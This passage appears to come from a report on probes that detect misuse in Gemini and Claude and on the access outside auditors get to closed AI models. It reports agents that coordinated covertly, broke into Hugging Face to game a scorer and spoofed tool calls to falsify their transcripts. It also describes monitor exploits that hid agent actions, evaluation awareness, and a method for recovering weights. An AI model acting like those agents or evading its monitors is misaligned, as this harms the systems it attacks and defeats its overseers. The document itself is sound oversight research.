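A maximum is sensitive to flukes, however. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores high enough by chance to set off the alarm, the risk of a false alarm is about 0.1% for a prompt of 100 tokens and nearly 100% for one of 900,000. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues therefore took a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and kept the highest average. A harmful request usually covers more neighbouring tokens than a chance spike does.

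| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted test error, all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
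| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also works, but it required 22 times the resources, because the internal states for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The window method gets most of the benefit by training only on short prompts. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the best versions. It tested about 2,500 probe designs and also produced ones that use a maximum. Its final design had a test error of 2.53%.

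These results may understate how well linear probes perform. When Kramár and colleagues tried their probes on the open-weight Gemma-2-9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings that suited larger probes. Those settings can't explain the linear probes' failure on long prompts, because the attention probe failed on them too.

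### Consulting a language model only in uncertain cases

Having a language model read every prompt costs over 10,000 times as much as running a probe, which reuses internal states that Gemini already computes to answer the user. Kramár and colleagues combined the two methods in a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt below the lower threshold as harmless and one above the upper threshold as an attack. It sends only the prompts that score in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

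The cascade reached a lower test loss than Flash alone at roughly 1/50th of the cost. This is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The results support the cost saving much more strongly than the gain in accuracy.

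Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 26.3% of those spread over several turns, while Flash missed 20.7% and 13.5%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also acknowledge that they studied prompts but not Gemini's replies, that their main tests covered only one kind of misuse, and that they didn't compare their designs with probes that read every layer.

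"Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini" reports that its findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from the test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes are wrong.

### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's published work on such probes began with a study of cost. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to recognise prompts seeking instructions for biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. To cope with long prompts, they kept a running average

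e_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 e_(t−1)

where s_t is the probe's score for token t, and used its highest value. Scores of 0, 0.9 and 0 give a peak of 0.45, while three scores of 0.9 in a row give 0.79, so a sustained signal counts for more than a spike.

This probe did better than a separate text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, and worse than one that used 9%. Kramár and colleagues tried the same method on Gemini (the second row of the table above), where it caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts. The 2025 study also did not test the probes against people trying to fool them. Some of its harmful test prompts came from attackers, but they had been attacking other Claude models and did not know about the probes.

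Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads Claude's reply as well as the prompt, and it joins the states from every layer into one vector. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a text classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

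z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Probes that classify a reply as the model writes it are awkward to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. A dangerous exchange may open with harmless sentences, and the usual penalty would train the probe to flag them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's penalty in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If z is −3, −2 and 4 for three tokens, the third gets 99.7% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly affects training.

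A version of the probe for Claude Sonnet 4 kept the success rate of recorded jailbreaks to about 1.4%, nearly as low as the rate with the Haiku classifier. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores requests without acting on the scores. Of all traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic says the system needs about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for its first such system.

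Hired attackers also tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got past the system on more than five of them. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous design. Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the most robust they tested, but the counts are too small to establish an improvement. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have yielded 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

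### Internal states in Anthropic's system cards

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring internal activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to *Section 4b*, part of a reader's summary of the card, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. An automated process sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which a feature reached its 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered these for worrying behaviour.

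*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists episodes of strategic manipulation, bypassed security and rule-breaking found through this process. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

This comes closer to detecting deception than the misuse probes do, but it is a way of choosing which transcripts to read. A cut-off at the 99th percentile always selects the most extreme cases, even if nothing is wrong, so it doesn't yield an error rate. The feature's name is also an interpretation. The feature responds to words such as "dishonest", so it may partly reflect the transcript's vocabulary.

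In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic reports suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it should behave worse once researchers suppress that recognition. Anthropic did this during tests of deception, flattery and harmful behaviour by agents. It also did so during a biology knowledge test, presumably to check whether the suppression damaged the model's abilities.

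Such experiments matter more as models' outputs more often express suspicion of being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this happened more often with Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, than with any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It cites interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing as further sources of evidence.

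### Dangerous requests and false answers

A person who reads a request for help with a nerve agent can usually see that it is dangerous. A text classifier can therefore do much the same job as a probe, and the probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute. A lie detector often has to find information that isn't in the text, and its labels are harder to get. Anthropic can label requests as harmful by applying written rules, but someone can label an answer as a lie only if they know what the model took to be true.

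*Constitutional Classifiers++* contains weak evidence that internal states add information. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less about which exchanges were most suspicious than two text classifiers did, and they worked better together than the two text classifiers did. But the probe read the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than Haiku and may simply understand disguised requests better. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for these combinations using the test set, which slightly inflates the results.

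The Gemini and Claude probes are therefore good evidence that simple probes can find dangerous content in the internal states of closed models, but weak evidence that they can find lies. Kramár and colleagues tested truthfulness on the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B. On TruthfulQA, their attention probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and logistic regression had 0.93, close to what Lee and colleagues found for Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

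### What outsiders can check

The two companies published different kinds of evidence about their systems.

| | Gemini probes | Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3,175 prompts, with a count for each type | Synthetic exchanges, generated from written rules |
| Threshold | Rule for choosing it | Share of traffic that the probe escalates |
| Errors | False alarms and misses on nine test sets | Share of real traffic flagged, weaknesses found per thousand attempts |
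| Outside tests | None mentioned | Attacks by government institutes and a research organisation |

Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because it counts correct and mistaken flags together, and the proportion of each is unknown. The number of dangerous exchanges the system missed is also unknown.

System cards for newer models describe the trade-off only in relative terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a wider safety margin for the misuse classifiers, which therefore still block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar choice. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but a fall in blocks can't show this, since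 a weaker classifier would also block less.

The Gemini figures are more detailed, but some are based on little data. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attacks but rightly excluded 1,711 that overlapped with training prompts, leaving 436. The false-alarm rates for harmless multi-turn security conversations are all consistent with a set of 61, in which one conversation would change the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

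The weighted test errors also don't match the published formula, which gives a missed attack a weight of 5. The reported errors, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash, follow from the individual error rates only if that weight is 2. With a weight of 5, they would be 4.2% and 3.1%, a wider gap. The probe would still perform well for the compute it uses, but calling it "comparable" to Flash would be more generous.

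Both companies describe their probes in enough detail for outsiders to program them. Kramár and colleagues also ran theirs on an open-weight model with public datasets, so outsiders can repeat that part. But they can't repeat the measurements on Gemini or Claude, which require the models' internal states and, in Google's case, prompts from real users.

Outsiders have so far tested whole systems. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Such attacks can show that a system fails, but they can't separate the probe's contribution from that of the text classifier behind it. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists *Constitutional Classifiers++* among its papers, which normally means that independent reviewers assessed the methods but didn't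 rerun the experiments. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, though outside evaluators' access to a model's internals varies.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

Most evidence about internal signs of falsehood comes from open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and few studies use models above 70 billion. Probe accuracy rises with size in that range. This trend gives no reason to expect the signal to vanish in larger models, but it doesn't establish how strong the signal is in them. Outsiders also can't tell how far they are extrapolating, because the architecture of models such as Claude is confidential.

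Another way to measure the distance is by capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it estimated a lag of three months, or about 7 points. Individual scores are uncertain. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 (interval 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 (interval 155 to 166).

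The lag is longer for cyberattacks, the subject of the Gemini probes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in this area at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

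The lag of a few months applies only to the best open-weight models, and most probe studies used much weaker ones, which are poorer stand-ins for closed models. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch's index, 29 points below GPT-5.5, and the 7B and 8B models in the probe studies are probably weaker still. Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on Kimi K3 are among the few that use a leading open-weight model. Simple linear probes that sufficed on the other large models fell behind on Kimi K3, which shows the danger of extrapolating.

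Similar capability doesn't guarantee similar internal states, since even further training of a single model can change the direction that a probe relies on. The general method carries over best. A probe trained on labelled examples from the target model detects dangerous content in Gemini and Claude much as it does in open-weight models, and it would probably detect some signs of false answers too. Developers need to find the best layer and threshold and measure the error rate again for each model.

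Kramár and colleagues ran their public datasets, including TruthfulQA, on Gemma. Google could run the same datasets on Gemini 2.5 Flash and publish the AUROC for each layer without releasing any weights. The results would show how well the internal signals of an open-weight model predict those of a closed model from the same company.

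## Access given to outside auditors of closed models

Outside auditors need a developer's permission to check its claims about a closed model, and the developer decides what to show them. In 2025 and 2026, developers let outside auditors query unreleased models, read the models' written reasoning, inspect code and question staff. There is no public evidence that any of these auditors ran a probe on a closed model's internal states. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence of what the models did than of why they did it.

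### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

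Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair one, because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way, which gives agents a reason to look for a way to cheat.

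OpenAI mainly provided a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Neither source contains internal states. Someone with the model's weights could have recomputed them from the transcripts, as Goyal and colleagues did for *Liars' Bench*. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the investigators couldn't send it a question. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without access to the model, the investigators also couldn't run much simpler experiments, such as giving an agent a solvable task to see whether it would still try to cheat.

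The investigators corrected some early mistakes once they had more data. For the first two of their three visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, selected by searching for the message board's address. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for an agent that organised hundreds of others.

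To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check is useful because the board and the transcripts are separate records, but OpenAI supplied both, so the check wouldn't reveal anything missing from both. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw nothing to contradict this.

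In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had tampered with the evidence by spoofing a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". METR couldn't rule out subtler cases.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million (an invented figure), the whole set would contain 6.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 37 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had to use AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, using about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

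GPT-5.6 Sol was an odd choice to analyze the attack, because about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR didn't catch Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

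This matters most for conclusions about motive. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

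Both conclusions depend on the agents' written reasoning, which there is some reason to trust here. The agents planned in detail how to fake the actions in their transcripts but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. A model that does expect people to read its reasoning may be less open. A probe on its internal states could then provide another check, but it might not be a very good one, since the probes in earlier experiments often did badly on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data.

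### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else of importance to the conclusions. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after comments from OpenAI. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions. They still stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for sharing so much data.

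The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the intrusion had gone and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The Indian Express objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the investigation to one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in. Jackson and Ford (2026) argue in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the limits of the investigation are more frightening than the incident. They also write that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, the first in late May.

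For the rest of the two months, the public has to rely on OpenAI. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, and other advisers to validate key findings, and that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. METR didn't see the report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreement. Access to internal states would have done little to fill this gap, because the investigators needed the missing weeks of transcripts and someone to show them the systems the agents had entered.

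### Shorter tests by competitors and institutes

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their in-house safety evaluations on each other's models. According to OpenAI, both companies tested models that were already public. OpenAI's tests checked whether models followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, hallucinated or schemed (covertly pursued aims the developer doesn't share). A tester can score all of these from what a model writes or does. The exchange brought in a competitor's expertise, but it didn't cover models still in development. OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-5, when the results came out in August.

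Government institutes sometimes get access earlier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the American and British institutes attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and searched its products for security flaws. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. It found two vulnerabilities that at first looked harmless. When CAISI combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. CAISI didn't need access to the model's internal states, because a working attack is enough to prove that the system is vulnerable.

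The public can learn little just from knowing that AISI tested the model behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release, because the institute might have had a few days of API access or full access to the weights.

In another 2026 test, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and ultimately got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days would also be too short for most probing studies, even if the developer allowed them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

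METR got broader access in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, neither of which an ordinary API account offers. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use in their own work.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would offer similar access. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to lead the first such arrangement. The evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's" and will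 be able to observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff.

Embedded evaluators may or may not get access to Claude's internal states. Employees who study how Claude works need to read its activations, but sales staff don't, and Anthropic hasn't said which employees' access the evaluators' access will resemble. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

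Anthropic's choice of Accenture raised doubts about the evaluator's independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. NPR reports that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking, among other things, that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and Accenture looks like a poor choice by that criterion. Anthropic didn't answer NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that don't mention the conflict.

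Anthropic is also in talks with METR, which would pay for its own part of the work. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and has disclosed that some of its people have close personal relationships with the companies' staff. In a field of a few dozen organisations, qualified evaluators without such ties may be hard to find.

The first findings from embedded work came from a pilot at OpenAI that predates these pledges. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood studied the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI required escorts on site and had them work on its devices, which never left the building.

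METR found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also reports two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

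In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, this was mostly outside-the-box access, because the evaluators studied code and documents around the models. This access exposed problems that reading a model's internal states would have missed, since even a perfectly accurate probe can't flag anything in traffic that the monitoring system doesn't cover.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon afterwards endorsed editorial independence. In October, however, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks in reporting that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared for their trade secrets. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators as they work and forbidding an evaluator embedded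 at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. A contract that Reuters saw bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but with new firms it reserves the right to comment on and approve what they write. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, Anthropic could stop it from publishing its findings. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions.

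That describes the Hugging Face investigation well but not the monitoring pilot. In the pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page document and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators expect more transparency next time. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control as late as 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed course.

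Reuters also quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that information about risk can overlap with trade secrets. Audits of internal states would make this problem worse. For example, reporting that signs of deception peak at layer 40 of 64 would reveal the model's depth, which a developer may consider secret. Years earlier, OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of two GPT-3.5 models. An auditor could instead give the layer's position as a share of total depth, but removing such details would make the result harder for other researchers to check.

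The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | What outsiders could see | Duration | Control over publication | What they couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange, 2025 | The other company's public models | Part of a summer | Both companies shared their findings | How unreleased models behave |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | An early version, then the released product | From July, with later follow-up | OpenAI published an account | Whether other flaws remain |
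| METR's study of four developers, 2026 | The most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | One month | Companies could redact; METR says whether this affected its conclusions | Risks from later models |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Transcripts with raw chains of thought, messages, interviews; no queries to the main model | Six days | OpenAI could redact; METR could say whether this mattered | Causes in training, the other weeks, the extent of the breach |
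| SecureBio and Astra, 2026 | The model before release | Four business days | SecureBio disclosed its working conditions | Whatever it cut for lack of time |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, 2026 | Code, documentation, some staff | Three weeks | A summary only; OpenAI could redact without the evaluators saying so | Whether the fixes work |
| Faculty at Anthropic, from 2026 | "Comparable to an employee's"; details open | Investment planned over five years | Under discussion | Depends on the final terms |

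### What auditors can check for themselves

An auditor who can query a model can prove that it is able to do something, or that a safeguard fails, by making it happen once. Proving that something doesn't happen is much harder. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), and that bound applies only to situations like those tested. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs. At a rate of 0.3%, 60 out of 20,000 agents would misbehave. The ExploitGym agents also acted together in ways that would have been hard to predict from testing one agent at a time.

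For past events, such as the July attack, auditors depend on the developer's records. They can compare these records, as METR did with the messages and transcripts, and ask for more when something doesn't fit. But they usually have to trust that the developer has handed over everything relevant. The same is true of claims about a model that no longer runs, and of claims that a flaw has been fixed, unless the auditors can try the attack again.

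Claims about internal states are the hardest to check. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Anthropic's experiments with suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested are a sensible response, but outsiders can't repeat them without access to the model's activations.

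Outsiders also can't measure the error rates of the probes that guard Gemini and Claude. If a developer gave an auditor the probe's scores for a set of the auditor's own labelled requests, the auditor could calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates without seeing the weights or activations. The auditor would still have to trust that the scores came from the probe and model in public use.

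## Arguments, laws and technical proposals for wider access

In the audits of 2025 and 2026, developers decided what outsiders could see. Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024 that audits based only on a model's inputs and outputs are too weak to rely on, and later experiments support part of that argument. Developers have serious reasons to limit access, especially the risk of weight theft. The European Commission can now demand access to weights and to a running model's state, while American laws and bills provide for auditors' access to "materials" or "systems" without mentioning either. Some technical arrangements would let an auditor run a probe while the model stays with the developer, but nobody has publicly shown them working on a full-scale closed model.

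### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues first argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so good answers can't rule out failures. Backdoors and jailbreaks are the hardest to find this way, since ordinary test questions rarely trigger them.

This is a point of logic, so experiments can't overturn it, but they can measure how much white-box access helps in practice. The results in *AuditBench* were less favourable than Casper and colleagues might have expected. Its white-box tools made almost no difference on average, and its best black-box tools did much better.

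Black-box results can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers supports this argument, although it used very small models. Auditors needed more than yes-or-no predictions to detect the substitution.

An outsider also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Outside attacks on Anthropic's misuse classifiers had this problem. Asking the model why it refused doesn't settle the question, because a model's explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

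White-box access adds several methods. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to improve an attack step by step. Casper and colleagues note that attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open-weight models, and then tried them on the closed models. Gradients can therefore produce strong attacks, and an outsider can sometimes benefit from them without white-box access to the target model.

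An auditor can also attack a model by changing its internal states while it runs. Every harmful prompt works by producing some internal state, so a model that stays safe under all changes up to a certain size is also safe against any prompt whose effect on those states is no larger. But such an attack may find failures that no real prompt can cause.

Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden. The sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues is the best evidence for this, although fine-tuning also misled the auditors about some of the harmless models.

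The weakest part of the argument concerns probes. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. They write that if no classifier could tell from the internal states whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against flattery than any set of sample answers. That is true, but such a result would be very unusual, because the user states their politics in the chat and a capable model almost certainly represents this information, whether or not it acts on it.

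Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators false confidence and lets careless developers claim a clean record. They fear black-box audits will become the standard simply because they came first. Experiments on models can't test these predictions about institutions.

The paper concludes that auditors should always state what access they had, and that audits that need more scrutiny should come with more access. Both conclusions are more modest than its title suggests. The first remains sound, given how much access has varied between recent audits. The second needs qualifying in light of the later experiments. In those, internal states helped most when auditors already knew what to look for and had labelled examples, and most of the gain came from the first hidden layer they saw.

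### The developers' case

Developers have long argued for less access. Casper and colleagues report that Google lobbied the EU in 2021 by claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. There are better arguments for limiting access that don't depend on it.

The strongest objection to wider access is that a model's weights could be stolen. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model for good without paying to train it. Casper and colleagues themselves cite evidence that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove almost all of a model's safety training, so a theft could harm the public as well as the company. Each additional person or machine with access to the weights gives a thief another way to get them.

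Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't remove the risk, because other data can reveal them. Suppose one step of a model multiplies a vector x by a secret matrix W to get y, and an auditor sees both x and y for two tokens:

| x | y = W x |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (4, 6) |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that W turns (0, 1) into (1, 3), which is the second column of W. Subtracting that column from the first row gives the first column, (2, 0), so the auditor has all of W. If x has 4,096 numbers, the auditor needs 4,096 independent pairs. A single prompt of a few thousand tokens could nearly supply them, since every token has its own vectors.

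A probe needs data that is less dangerous to share. It can work with the states of a single layer, and computing the next layer's state from them takes more than a simple multiplication. But an API that returned both the last layer's states and the full list of logits would let users recover the output matrix in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, because a small subset of the weights would reveal little, while other data could reveal a lot.

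Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an auditor can simply remember them. The length of even a single internal state reveals a model's width. Brundage and colleagues also count training data, internal tools and security documents as sensitive assets. They point out that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which could exclude some members of an international audit team.

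User privacy matters for only some audits. An auditor who writes the test prompts needs no user data, but measuring how often a deployed probe wrongly flags real requests requires real conversations. Replacing the text with internal states wouldn't make the data anonymous, since probes can detect the subject of a prompt from those states.

Finally, few people are qualified to do this work, and several companies may share the same evaluators. An evaluator who learns that a training method failed at one company will still know this when working for a competitor. Casper and colleagues reply that employees are a greater risk, because developers regularly hire each other's researchers. That may be true, but auditors add to this risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate teams for sensitive material, which companies already use in mergers, and cooling-off periods between jobs. They would also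 bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Each of these rules would further reduce the number of available evaluators.

Other industries show that the risk of leaks is manageable. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality rules, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They believe similar measures could reduce the risk to about the level that developers' employees already pose. They concede that without new laws, developers might not be able to hold outside auditors to the rules as firmly as they hold their own staff.

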